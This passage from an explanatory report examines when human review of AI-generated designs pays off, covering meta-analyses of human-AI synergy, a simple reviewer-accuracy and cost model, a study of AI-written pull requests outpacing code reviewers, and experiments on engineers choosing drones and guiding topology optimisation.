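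The researchers started in June 2026 with a search of two databases and the studies covered by twelve earlier reviews, including a meta-analysis of creativity studies by Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel. This gave them 1,759 records. An agent then collected every paper that cited or was cited by an included paper, which took the total to 15,495. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol screened the titles and abstracts and kept 2,403. GPT-6 Astra, also from OpenAI, looked for each paper's full text, decided whether it qualified, and copied out the means, standard deviations and numbers of participants. It also recorded features such as the type of task and whether the AI explained its output. 420 papers qualified, with 1,955 results.

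The researchers reviewed little of the AI's work. They checked 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check, then had Claude Fable 5.1, a model from a different company, check another 30 at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions on full papers. The disagreements on full papers arose because it couldn't access the text. In the extraction sample, it found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes.

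A sample of 30 is too small to rule out a modest error rate. If one paper in twenty contained an extraction error, a random sample of 30 would miss all of those papers about 21% of the time. The researchers also warn that models from different companies may make the same mistakes. They want larger independent audits that also check how the agents classified the features of each experiment. Any claim about which kinds of collaboration work best depends on those classifications.

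### What changes with generative AI

The new averages are close to the old ones, although the two meta-analyses have almost no studies in common. People with generative AI beat people alone by 0.53, with an interval from 0.45 to 0.61. They fell short of the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35, with an interval from 0.18 to 0.52. The intervals for synergy in the two meta-analyses overlap, so there is no good evidence that generative AI makes the shortfall worse. But although synergy rose between 2020 and 2023, it clearly didn't go on to become positive on average.

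The synergy figure rests on the 171 results with an AI-alone score, which come from only 54 of the 451 experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues flagged eight of the 54 as outliers, and without those eight the figure shrinks to −0.20, which is still statistically significant. Experimenters who test the AI alone may also choose different tasks from those who don't, perhaps ones where they expect the AI to do well.

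| | 2024, mostly older AI | 2026, generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Against the human alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 (−0.20 without outliers) |
| Where the AI is stronger alone | Larger gain over the human alone | Larger gain over the human alone |
| Creation tasks | More synergy than decision tasks | No such advantage claimed |
| AI explains its output | No clear difference | Larger gain over the human alone |
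| Participants are crowdworkers | No clear difference | Smaller gain over the human alone |
| Division of labour | No clear difference, from four results | Larger gain over the human alone, and more synergy |

For design, the most important question is whether creation tasks still have an advantage. In their account of the new results, Vaccaro and colleagues link more synergy to division of labour but do not say the same of creation tasks. They report that people and AI working alone performed about equally well on creation tasks, while the AI did much better on decision tasks. If the AI has caught up with people at creation, one possible source of the old advantage is gone. For now, the advantage remains a finding from 34 results with older systems, and it would be unwise to rely on it when deciding how to review designs.

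The gain from combining people with AI may also have shrunk in cases where people are better than the AI. In these cases, beating people alone counts as synergy, and the 2024 gain of 0.46 was the most hopeful result in the first meta-analysis. In the 2026 data, the combination beat people alone by a wide margin when the AI was better, but not when people were, so the newer experiments don't seem to reproduce a gain close to that size.

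Explanations made little difference in the 2024 data, where average synergy was −0.25 with them and −0.21 without. In the newer data, people whose AI explained its output gained more over people working alone, but the researchers report no matching improvement in synergy. One possible reason is that explanations persuade people to accept more of what the AI produces. If the AI is usually right, this brings people's scores closer to the AI's own, but to beat it they would have to use the explanations to find its mistakes.

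Division of labour is the most promising change. In the 2024 data, only three experiments gave people and AI separate sub-tasks in advance. In two of them, the combination did better than either alone, for example when an AI classified the images it was surer of and passed the rest to a person. The three experiments gave four results, with an average synergy of +0.22, but the interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87. In the 2026 data, division of labour is associated with more synergy (p = 0.031), meaning that a difference at least this large would arise about 3% of the time if division of labour had no effect.

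That evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers tested many features and didn't correct for the number of tests. If there are no real effects, ten independent tests have about a 40% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05. Experimenters who split a task may also have chosen one that was easy to split. Vaccaro and colleagues treat all of these associations as ideas to test in controlled experiments, not as established causes.

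### How much of this applies to reviewing designs?

The 2024 experiments resemble design review in that people usually made the final decision, but most of the things they judged were unlike designs. In 312 of the 370 results, they answered yes or no or picked a category, such as the species of a bird. Approving or rejecting a bracket is also a yes-or-no decision, but a bracket has no correct label, and the reviewer can also change it.

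One of the three experiments with a division of labour comes closer. As Vaccaro and colleagues describe it, an AI summarised a post and a person could then edit the summary. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, which was better than the AI's unedited ones (4.7) but worse than those people wrote from scratch (5.8). The researchers count this as division of labour because one party drafted and the other edited. It could just as well count as ordinary review, so the results for division of labour depend heavily on the definition. This is also only one experiment, and its AI was weak by current standards.

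Many participants weren't professionals. Crowdworkers supplied 164 of the 370 results in 2024, and in the newer data they gained less from AI than other participants did. An engineer who knows her field might therefore gain more over working alone than the averages suggest. It is less clear whether she and the AI together would beat the better of the two, since the 2024 data show no reliable difference in synergy between crowdworkers and others. Participants also had little chance to learn the AI's habits. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human-AI synergy*, re-analysed the same 74 papers and found that the typical study had a single session with no feedback on outcomes. They also found tentative evidence that synergy was higher in studies that gave feedback. A reviewer who works with one design tool for a year may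 come to know its weaknesses as well as the birdwatchers with notes did.

The averages also provide little information about rare disasters. In *Peer Review Information*, Nature Human Behaviour's file of referees' comments on the 2024 paper, a referee of an early draft argued that people supervise AI in high-stakes work because they fear unusual failures, and that even an error rate of 0.1% can cripple a software system. An experiment in which 25 people each judge 30 items gives 750 judgements. A failure that happens once in a thousand times would probably turn up once or not at all, and would barely change the average if it did. In reply, the researchers added their discussion of rare errors and harm-weighted scores. But the pooled figures still don't measure whether reviewers catch such failures, so a firm that hires reviewers for this purpose can't tell from −0.23 or −0.35 whether they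 are succeeding.

*AutoAnalysis* includes only peer-reviewed papers, and peer review takes time, so many of its experiments will have used models well behind those that now produce designs. If the pattern by relative skill holds, better models will help people more, and people's interference will lower the models' performance more. The same referee made a similar prediction, that the combination would rarely beat the better party as the technology improved. That is an extrapolation, and it assumes people will keep working with AI as they did in the experiments.

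The comparison only works for jobs that a person and an AI can each do alone. Suppose a firm needs a bracket for an old building with no reliable drawings. An AI can generate and simulate thousands of shapes, which no engineer could do by hand, but it can't visit the building to measure the wall or ask the owner which pipes have to stay. Neither could finish the job alone, so there is no solo score to compare with the combination's. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that their 2024 analysis leaves out such tasks. The newer analysis still requires a score for the human alone, so it leaves out anything that people can do only with AI.

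## When does human review improve an AI's design enough to be worth its cost?

Whether a firm should have its engineers review its AI's designs depends on how often the designs are good, how well the engineers tell good ones from bad, and what replaces the ones they reject. A simple model shows how these factors work together. Its numbers are invented, and nobody has fitted it to data.

### Rejecting a design and replacing it

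Suppose an AI's design is good with probability p. A reviewer rejects a share s of the bad designs (her detection rate) and a share f of the good ones (her wrong-rejection rate). A person then replaces each rejected design, and the replacement is good with probability h.

Review improves the result when she rejects a bad design and the replacement is good, which has probability (1 − p)sh. It spoils the result when she rejects a good design and the replacement is bad, which has probability pf(1 − h). In all other cases the result is the same as it would have been without her. The change in the chance of a good result is therefore

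(1 − p)sh − pf(1 − h)

For example, a person whose own designs are good 60% of the time (h = 0.6) might catch 60% of bad AI designs (s = 0.6) and wrongly reject 20% of good ones (f = 0.2). If p = 0.70, then 100 AI designs include 70 good ones and 30 bad ones. She rejects 14 of the good ones and 18 of the bad ones, and replaces all 32 with her own designs, of which 19.2 are good on average. Adding the 56 good designs she approved gives 75.2 good designs, so her review raises the chance of a good result from 0.70 to 0.752. This is synergy, since she would manage only 0.60 alone.

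With a better AI, where p = 0.95, only 5 designs in 100 are bad. She rejects 3 of those and 19 good ones, and about 13 of the 22 replacements are good. Her review therefore lowers the chance of a good result from 0.95 to 0.892. She reviews as well as before, but there are fewer bad designs to catch and more good ones to wrongly reject.

Review beats the AI alone only if

s/f > [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − h)/h]

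The reviewer's ratio of s to f is 3. That is high enough for review to help at p = 0.70, where she needs 1.6, but not at p = 0.95, where she needs 12.7. She could reach 12.7 by cutting her wrong rejections from 20% to under 5%. At her present rates, review stops helping once p passes about 0.82.

If p is below about 0.43, she approves so many bad designs that she would do better to ignore the AI and design everything herself. Synergy is therefore possible only between this lower limit and the upper one. The upper limit fits the pooled finding that combinations tend to do worse than the AI alone when the AI is better than the person. In the model, though, her review can still improve the results when the AI is somewhat better than she is.

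### Sending the design back to the AI

Suppose instead that the rejected design goes back to the AI, which makes an independent new attempt. The replacement is now good with probability p instead of h, and the change becomes

(1 − p)sp − pf(1 − p) = p(1 − p)(s − f)

This is positive whenever s exceeds f, so any reviewer who does better than chance improves the result, even if she can't design anything herself. With p = 0.95, the reviewer who lowered the chance of a good design to 0.892 now raises it to 0.969.

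| AI alone | Human alone | Review, and a person replaces rejected designs | Review, and the AI tries again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 58.4% | 49.6% |
| 70% | 60% | 75.2% | 78.4% |
| 95% | 60% | 89.2% | 96.9% |

These figures assume that nobody reviews the second attempt. If she reviews every attempt until she approves one, the chance that the approved design is good is p(1 − f) / [p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − s)]. That comes to 82.4% for p = 0.70 and 97.4% for p = 0.95.

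### When the brief itself is hard

The assumption that errors are independent is a strong one, because an AI that has misread an ambiguous brief may misread it again, and some briefs are hard for anyone.

Let q be the chance that a second AI attempt succeeds after the first has failed. If both attempts are equally likely to succeed overall, a good design followed by a bad one is as common as the reverse, so the change is (1 − p)q(s − f). With p = 0.70 and independent attempts, q is also 0.70 and review adds 8.4 percentage points. If q is only 0.30, review adds 3.6 points. If the AI always fails a brief again after failing it once, review adds nothing, however accurate the reviewer is.

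Human replacements also help less when the person tends to fail on the same briefs as the AI. Suppose she succeeds 40% of the time on briefs where the AI failed and about 69% of the time on the rest. With p = 0.70, she still averages 60%, but review now adds 2.8 points instead of 5.2.

A reviewer who explains what was wrong may do better than either formula suggests, because the AI's next attempt has information the first one lacked.

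*Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) measured something close to how often people and machines fail on the same problems. People and several image-recognition networks said what each of 4,800 noisy images showed and how confident they were. The estimated correlation in underlying confidence was about 0.4 between a person and a machine, about 0.7 between two people, and between 0.65 and 0.75 between two machines. The machines were different networks, so two attempts by a single AI would presumably have even more in common.

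Steyvers and colleagues also derived a condition for complementarity, which they define more strictly than synergy. A person and a machine together must beat both a pair of people and a pair of machines. For two equally able judges with correlation ρ, combining their judgements strengthens the signal by a factor of √(2/(1 + ρ)). Adding a second machine whose correlation with the first is 0.7 therefore strengthens the signal by about 8%, while adding an equally able person whose correlation is 0.4 strengthens it by about 20%. But their condition implies that, at these correlations, a second machine helps more than a person whose own signal is less than about 79% as strong as the machine's.

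In that study, a statistical formula combined the judgements, and each image had a right answer. A reviewer has to combine her judgement with the AI's in her head, and she may do it badly. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who treats the AI's recommendation as independent of what she knows, even when both rest on the same evidence. For example, if she and the AI rely on the same engineering handbook, their agreement is weaker evidence than she thinks.

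*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* proves that a person working with an AI always does better than the person alone if the overlap between their information is below one half. The pair also does better than the AI alone, but only if the AI's precision is below a ceiling. That ceiling is about 1.6 times the person's own precision when the overlap is exactly one half and neither has any prior knowledge. So in this model too, an AI can become too precise for a person to improve. However, the model is about estimates and doesn't include a person replacing a rejected design.

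*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) gives an even stricter result. If the correlation between a person's errors and the AI's exceeds a certain threshold, no rule that combines their answers by confidence can beat the better of the two. The threshold shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√(K − 1) for K options, so with sixteen options it is about a quarter of its value with two. The result applies only to combining existing answers, not to discussion that produces new ones. It could therefore limit a reviewer who picks one of sixteen drones, but a reviewer who sends them all back for redesign could avoid that limit.

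### What review costs

Even when review improves designs, it may not be worth paying for. Let V be how much more a good design is worth than a bad one, including any harm it avoids. Review pays if

gain × V > cost of review + (share rejected × cost of a redesign)

Suppose it costs $100 to review a design and $1,000 for a person to replace it. At p = 0.70, the reviewer rejects 32% of designs, so the average cost is $420 per design. The gain is 5.2 percentage points, so review is worthwhile only if a good design is worth at least about $8,100 more than a bad one. If the AI makes the replacement for $10, the average cost falls to $103 and the gain rises to 8.4 points, so a good design needs to be worth only about $1,200 more than a bad one.

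As the AI improves, review is worth its cost only for designs with more at stake. If the AI makes the replacements, the break-even value is about $5,400 at p = 0.95 and $26,000 at p = 0.99. Many advertisements would fall below that, and a bridge would be far above it. Reviewers who rarely see a bad design may also become less attentive, which would lower s and raise the break-even value further.

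Instead of paying for human review, a firm could pay for a more accurate AI. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues ran experiments on how an AI's performance depends on its data, computing power and size, and concluded that good performance may be cheap but near-perfect accuracy is disproportionately expensive. Past some point, it may cost less to have a person catch the remaining errors than to train the AI to avoid them.

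The cost of review also depends on how much work each check covers. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) treats production as a sequence of steps, in which an AI can carry out several neighbouring steps as one unbroken chain. A firm could then have a person check only the chain's final output.

This saves reviewers' time, but errors build up along the chain. If a design takes five steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds 95% of the time, the finished design is good only 77% of the time. In the model with human replacements, review does harm when the success rate is 95% but helps when it is 77%. One check at the end could therefore improve the design even where checking each of the five steps would make it worse. This assumes that s, f and h are the same for the whole design as for one step, which is probably optimistic.

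But if a person waits until the end to check, the AI may have spent most of the job working towards the wrong thing. Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, ask where to place a fixed number of checks in a long job. They assume that the AI drifts further from what the person wants the longer it works without a check, and that later checks take more work because there is more to read. Under these and some more technical assumptions, they prove that the gaps between checks should never get shorter as the job goes on. In a ten-stage job with three checks, a person could check after stages 1, 3 and 6. They report that experiments in which AI agents wrote literature reviews and built web pages supported the principle. The principle gives an economic reason for the engineering boards' view that an engineer should be involved from the start.

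### When output outgrows the reviewers

All of this assumes that the reviewer's time and attention keep up with the AI, but at one software company they didn't. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company did not limit spending on AI tools.

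The company roughly reached the target in the tenth month. Active developers opened an average of 44.3 pull requests each in April 2026, 2.09 times the monthly average of 21.2 in early 2025. By then, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. The researchers attribute only part of the increase to AI. Their main estimate, which compares developers with their colleagues in the same month, is that AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46. They also checked whether developers had met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, but the median pull request had grown from 35 lines to 61.

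Because the number of developers had also grown, the total number of pull requests was 3.1 times as high as before, while the number of reviewers was only 1.5 times as high. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many pull requests to review, and the pull requests were typically longer.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
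| Pull requests that an AI reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests that a person approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

As the workload doubled, the typical reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, while her approvals without comment roughly doubled. Those approvals don't prove that she failed to read the code, since good code may need no comment. But the steady number of reviews with comments suggests that reviewers had no more time to give.

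Pull requests written by AI also took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. They drew about 9% more human comments but no more rounds of revision. Writing the code had become cheap, however. In April 2026 the company spent $856 per developer on Claude Code, its main AI tool, or roughly $19 per pull request. Generating another attempt may therefore cost less than paying an engineer to read the first one.

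The pattern in open-source software is less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public AI projects at 224 organisations. Somebody other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The share was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with signs of AI, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for much of it. Among contributors classed as fleet operators, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. In another open-source sample, from *On Autopilot?* (2026), most pull requests made by a person with an AI closed without explicit review.

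### Do flat revert rates show that quality held?

At the company He and colleagues studied, the usual signs of trouble barely changed. Developers merged 85% of pull requests, down from 91%, which the researchers regard as essentially flat. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change, known as reverts, fell slightly.

The merge rate is weak evidence of quality because lenient reviewers approve bad code as readily as good code. Reverts are better evidence because they happen when merged code has caused trouble, but somebody has to notice the trouble and decide to undo the change. If 5% of merged changes are faulty and people notice and revert 40% of those, the revert rate is 2%. If the faulty share rises to 8% but people notice and revert only 25% of them, it is still 2%.

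People may well notice fewer faults when they read less of the code, although users and automated tests will still find some. Developers with AI tools may also prefer to patch a fault instead of reverting the change. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. The researchers couldn't tell whether the fixes were for old faults or new ones. They found no sign that developers were especially likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within 7 or 14 days of merging AI-written code. That is mildly reassuring, but they had no data on which files each fix changed.

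They also found that AI-written pull requests were about six percentage points less likely to be reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones. This figure doesn't measure how often AI-written changes were later undone. The difference could simply mean that people prefer to do reverts themselves.

He and his colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they can't rule out problems that emerge more slowly, such as hidden defects or code that is hard to maintain. Reverts may also have stayed flat because the comments people stopped writing had rarely caught anything serious. This would fit the model if the AI's code was already good. To find out, the company could ask experienced engineers to examine a random selection of merged changes from before and after the mandate, without telling them which is which, and compare the number of faults they find.

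The company kept its output moving by letting code skip human review. In software more widely, much of the extra code hasn't become finished products. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Adopting the full range of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised, raised the number of commits (saved bundles of changes) by 180%, projects by 50%, and releases by only 30%.

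The researchers attribute this to stages of the work that still depend on people, including reviewing pull requests and launching apps. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what the AI produces and the human effort that follows, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. To see how tight this is, suppose a single stage combines AI output A with human effort H in equal weights, using the standard formula for this kind of production:

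output = (0.5A⁻³ + 0.5H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 follows from the elasticity of 0.25. If A and H are both 1, output is 1. From there, doubling A raises output by 21%, and making A infinite raises it by only 26%, because H hasn't changed. The equal weights are invented, and the researchers' own model has several stages.

Releases are an imperfect measure of what developers finish, since one release can contain many more improvements than another. Demirer and colleagues also found more new apps overall across four app marketplaces, but no increase in total use during the first three months after launch. The new apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them. The data can't show which explanation is right, or how much of the shortfall in releases comes from review and how much from other human work.

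### Reviewing a sample, or the riskiest designs

If a firm can't review all of the AI's designs, it can review a random sample to learn how good they are in general, or focus on those where a mistake is most likely or would do the most harm.

Sampling suits designs that one process produces in large numbers, such as variants of an advertisement. If reviewers find too many bad designs in the sample, the firm can stop the batch and repair the process. The sample has to be larger when reviewers miss some of the bad designs. If 5% of designs are bad, a perfect reviewer needs to check 59 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one, while a reviewer who detects 60% of bad designs needs to check 99.

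Wrong rejections make the sample harder to interpret. Suppose the reviewer from the model, with s = 0.6 and f = 0.2, checks 100 designs. If 5% of the AI's designs are bad, she rejects 22 on average, of which 19 are good. If 20% are bad, she rejects 28. The number varies by about four from sample to sample through chance alone, so she could easily miss that the AI had become four times as likely to produce a bad design. A larger sample would help, as would having a second person re-examine her rejections.

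Sampling also leaves some designs unchecked. If a firm reviews one bridge in ten, it builds the other nine without review, so high-stakes designs call for selection by risk instead. To rank designs using the cost condition, the firm estimates the gain from reviewing each one, multiplies it by V, and assigns reviewers to the designs with the highest expected return per hour.

Suppose an AI writes 1,000 changes to an online shop's software, and a reviewer has time to read 100. Of the 100 changes that affect payments, 20% are faulty, compared with 2% of the other 900. If the reviewer detects 60% of the faulty changes she reads, she will catch about two in a random sample of 100, which contains about four. If she reads the 100 payment changes instead, she will catch 12. Payment faults are also likely to cost the shop more than other faults.

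The 18 faulty changes among the other 900 then reach customers unreviewed. The ranking could also be wrong, and a firm that never checks its "safe" changes won't find out. It could use ten of its 100 reviews on randomly chosen low-risk changes. In this example, it would miss about one more payment fault, but over time it would learn whether the 2% estimate is right.

*Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) simulates a similar choice, with one review to allocate among three kinds of work in each of thirty periods. Sending each review where it was most valuable at the time produced 2.8% more total output than dividing the reviews evenly. When all three kinds of work had to succeed for the result to count, the advantage was almost 11%. This suggests that targeting matters more for something like an aircraft, whose parts must all work, than for a set of unrelated advertisements.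 But unlike the people running the simulation, a firm has to estimate the error rates.

He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which pull requests can go through without human review, and keep track of the code that people no longer read. A licensed engineer has less freedom, because the rules require her to have been in control of every set of plans she seals. Checking one set in ten doesn't allow her to seal the other nine. She can still use risk to decide which calculations to redo by hand.

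## How well do engineers choose and change AI-generated designs?

Engineering students can usually find a strong AI-generated design when they have its performance figures, but they choose badly from pictures. There is less evidence on how well engineers change AI designs. In one older experiment, an AI helped weak teams and hurt strong ones. A promising newer system has not yet been tested with working engineers. None of these studies compares people alone, the AI alone and the two together, so none can show that the combination does better than either one alone.

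### Choosing from pictures and from numbers

Of the 156 students in the drone study by Xu and colleagues, 29 were drone hobbyists and 127 were in an engineering design course. Each student solved three problems, choosing from two, eight and sixteen AI-generated drones. They made each choice three times, first using 3D renderings they could rotate, then performance data in tables and charts, then both. The table gives the share of students who picked the drone that the researchers' formula ranked best.

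| Drones to choose from | Random pick | Renderings only | Data only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 10.6% | 96.9% | 63.8% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 1.3% | 47.5% | 30.0% |
| 16 | 6.3% | 0.6% | 41.3% | 24.4% |

These percentages imply 160 respondents, not 156, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

People who saw only renderings did much worse than chance, so the pictures must have made them less likely to choose the best-scoring drones. They preferred conventional shapes, which Xu and colleagues define as symmetrical, with the body and all the propellers on one level. Only five of the sixteen drones in the largest problem were conventional. Those five received 89% of the choices when people saw only renderings, 11% when they saw only data and 46% when they saw both.

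Xu and colleagues report effect sizes as Cohen's d, which here is the average within-person change divided by the standard deviation of those changes. For the engineering students, the advantage of data over renderings was 2.31 with two drones, 0.90 with eight and 0.83 with sixteen. The advantage of data alone over data with renderings was smaller, at 0.63, 0.30 and 0.30. The hobbyists showed the same pattern, though their advantage from leaving out the renderings wasn't statistically significant with sixteen drones. Because these effect sizes are based on within-person changes, they aren't on the same scale as the Hedges' g values in the meta-analyses.

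### Were the students wrong to distrust odd-looking drones?

The two-drone problem gives the clearest evidence that pictures can mislead. The unusual drone hovers longer than the conventional one (429 seconds versus 212), lifts more (50 kilograms versus 27) and costs less ($657 versus $845). It is better on every criterion in the formula, so it would rank first however the researchers weighted them. Yet of the 155 people who chose it from the data, 55 switched to the conventional drone when they could also see the renderings.

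They may still have had good reasons. The instructions warned them that the designs might not work in real life and asked them to consider factors the AI hadn't simulated. One student wrote of the drone with the best statistics, "I don't think it would actually work in real life." Another ruled out asymmetrical drones because specialised parts would make maintenance harder and more expensive. Nobody built the drones, so we don't know whether these worries were justified.

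With more drones to choose from, the best choice depends on how the scoring formula weights each measure, and the formula in effect counts lifting power twice. In the largest problem it ranked design 20985 first, but people who saw both data and renderings most often chose design 15317, a conventional drone that hovers for 194 seconds, lifts 154 kilograms and costs $806, about half as much as design 20985. A fire department that needs to carry ten kilograms of cameras could reasonably prefer the cheaper drone.

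The scoring also favoured the data-only condition, because the researchers calculated the best drone from figures shown on the participants' screens. A student who spotted a real weakness in a rendering and chose another drone would score lower for accuracy.

Counting only exact matches with the formula makes the harm from renderings look larger than it was. Weighting each of the sixteen drones by how often people picked it gives the average drone they chose:

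| How people chose | Hover time | Maximum lift | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 151 s | 86 kg | $1,305 |
| Renderings only | 129 s | 88 kg | $1,351 |
| Both | 193 s | 139 kg | $1,085 |
| Data only | 211 s | 144 kg | $1,121 |

Adding renderings to the data reduced the share of "correct" choices from 41% to 24%. But the average chosen drone had only 9% less hover time and 3% less lift, and it cost 3% less. Most people who no longer chose the top-ranked drone chose another good one. Choosing from renderings alone produced drones that hovered for less time and cost more than a random pick.

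Another weakness is that participants seem to have seen the renderings first, the data second and both last, so some of the late switching could come from tiredness or from feeling that they should change their answer when asked again. Xu and colleagues also disclose that they changed how they defined the best drone after collecting the data. The results for eight and sixteen drones differed drastically under the old definition but not under the new one.

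Xu and colleagues recommend showing engineers fewer designs at once, because accuracy was lower with eight or sixteen drones than with two. However, each number of drones was used in a different problem, and the two-drone problem had an unusually easy answer. Xu and colleagues also suggest letting engineers work from numbers before they see renderings. The participants did something close to this, yet over a third of those who had chosen the better-scoring drone in the two-drone problem still abandoned it. It might help more to ask engineers who reject a high-scoring design to name the fault they suspect, so that someone can simulate or test it.

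The study has no human-alone baseline, because nobody designed a drone without the AI. It also doesn't report which drone the AI itself would have recommended. It therefore can't show augmentation or synergy.

### When the problem changes halfway

*A cautionary tale about the impact of AI on human design teams* (Zhang, Raina and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which people worked on designs with help from a deep-learning AI, rather than only selecting designs the AI had made. They designed truss bridges, which are frames of bars usually joined in triangles. Partway through, the researchers abruptly changed the problem, as a client might.

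Before the change, the AI helped low-performing teams, but it hurt high-performing teams both before and after. Carnegie Mellon University's *Human & AI Hybrid Teams*, a summary of the research, reports that AI-assisted teams did better than human-only teams at first but later only matched them or did worse. It attributes the high-performing teams' losses to mental overload and misplaced confidence, which it calls an "illusion of success".

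A simpler mechanism than overload or false confidence could produce part of this pattern. Suppose the AI's suggestions score 70 points, a weak team's own ideas score 50 and a strong team's score 90. If both teams move halfway towards the AI's suggestions, the weak team rises to 60 and the strong team falls to 80.

That doesn't explain why the weak teams' advantage disappeared after the change. The AI may have handled the new problem worse, or teams that relied on it may have learned less from the old one. An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by taking the AI away from some teams when the problem changes.

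The AI predates today's large language models, so the size of its effect is weak evidence about current tools. The study compared teams with and without the AI, and shows that AI can help weak designers but fail to help strong ones on the same task. It has no score for the AI alone, so it can't show whether either group did better than the AI would have by itself.

### Asking the engineer before the design is finished

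A newer system at MIT prompts an engineer for changes while the computer is still designing. Ha, Alam and colleagues (2026) describe it in *AI-Guided Human-In-the-Loop Inverse Design of High Performance Engineering Structures*, which has since appeared in the journal *Communications Engineering*. They built it for topology optimisation, in which a program calculates where to put material within a given space.

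The program divides the space into a grid of small elements and gives each a density between 0 (empty) and 1 (solid). In its basic form, it solves this problem:

minimise c = UᵀKU, subject to KU = F and a fixed amount of material

F is the load, U is how far each point moves under it, and K describes the structure's stiffness. The compliance, c, gets smaller as the structure gets stiffer. The program also sets each element's stiffness in proportion to the cube of its density. A half-dense element therefore uses half the material of a solid one but provides only an eighth of the stiffness, so the program tends to produce elements that are either solid or empty.

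This formula doesn't cover everything an engineer cares about. A slender bar can make a structure stiff but buckle (bow sideways) under compression. A joint where many bars meet can be hard to manufacture. Engineers often deal with these problems by editing the finished design. Ha and colleagues cite an interview with a designer who had thickened parts that looked too thin. Other researchers have found that edits like this can undo some of the benefit of optimisation.

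The MIT system pauses the optimiser after 50 rounds, when a rough layout has appeared. An AI model draws an ellipse around the region it predicts the engineer will want to change. The engineer can accept, adjust or reject the ellipse, and sets a new minimum thickness for the bars inside. The optimiser then resumes with that minimum and can rearrange the rest of the structure to suit. In an example from an earlier version without the AI suggestions, an engineer doubled the minimum thickness around three thin bars, and the optimiser replaced them with two thicker ones.

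Ha and colleagues demonstrated the system on an L-shaped bracket. The AI took 0.1 seconds to suggest an elliptical region around the longest bar. The user spent 15 seconds adjusting the ellipse and tripled the minimum thickness inside it. The final bracket could bear a 39% higher load before buckling. The whole process took 344 seconds, while an ordinary run of the optimiser took 329.

However, the 39% and the 15 extra seconds come from different comparisons. The researchers compared the final bracket's buckling load with that of the rough layout at the 50-round pause, but its design time with that of a completed ordinary run. The finished bracket from an ordinary run might buckle at a higher or lower load than the rough layout, so comparing the two finished brackets would show how much the engineer's change added.

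In a second example, six bars met at one joint, some of them only 20.4° apart. After the user thickened the area around the joint, five bars met there, at least 40.9° apart. The new joint looks easier to make, but the researchers didn't manufacture it or measure its cost.

### Whose feedback did the AI learn from?

The researchers trained the AI model on synthetic feedback, not feedback from real engineers. Winn's MIT News article, *New AI 'copilot' lets engineers guide structural designs as algorithms create them*, describes the data as probable human feedback on matters such as looks, performance and ease of manufacture. The preprint by Ha and colleagues describes a narrower data set, in which a program drew an ellipse around either the longest bar or the joint with the most bars in each of many computer-generated structures. The researchers then trained the AI to predict those ellipses.

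For the longest bar, they had 109,722 examples and kept a fifth of them for testing. Each prediction's score was the overlap between the predicted and labelled regions divided by the total area the two cover, so a perfect match scores 1. The average score was 0.58 for the longest bar and 0.45 for the busiest joint. Some scores were low because the labelling program had picked the wrong bar. Others were low because the AI marked several long bars where the label allowed only one, an error an engineer could quickly correct.

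A better score wouldn't show that engineers want to change those regions. An experienced engineer might leave the longest bar alone and worry about a short one near a bolt hole. Ha and colleagues say they need studies with real users to collect genuine preferences and test whether the system saves time. Wang's thesis, *Data Acquisition for Enhancing Human-Informed Topology Optimization*, presents a survey application meant to support the tool's development.

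Ha and colleagues argue that the AI assistant can't improve a design by itself, because it doesn't change the optimiser's goals or limits. A person working without it has to find the right region by trial and error. They think the two together could do better than either alone, but leave the test to future work. That test would need a stronger AI baseline than the one in their demonstration, where the user improved the bracket by thickening its longest bar, which a program could do automatically. Another program could include resistance to buckling among its goals from the start, though this would take more computing. Carstensen, the paper's senior author, told Winn that there is room for both approaches, and that the collaborative one suits cases that really need human input.

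No engineer designed the bracket without the optimiser, so there is also no human-alone baseline. The demonstrations show that a small intervention can usefully change a design, but not how often an ordinary engineer would choose the right intervention.

### What happens when nobody checks for strength

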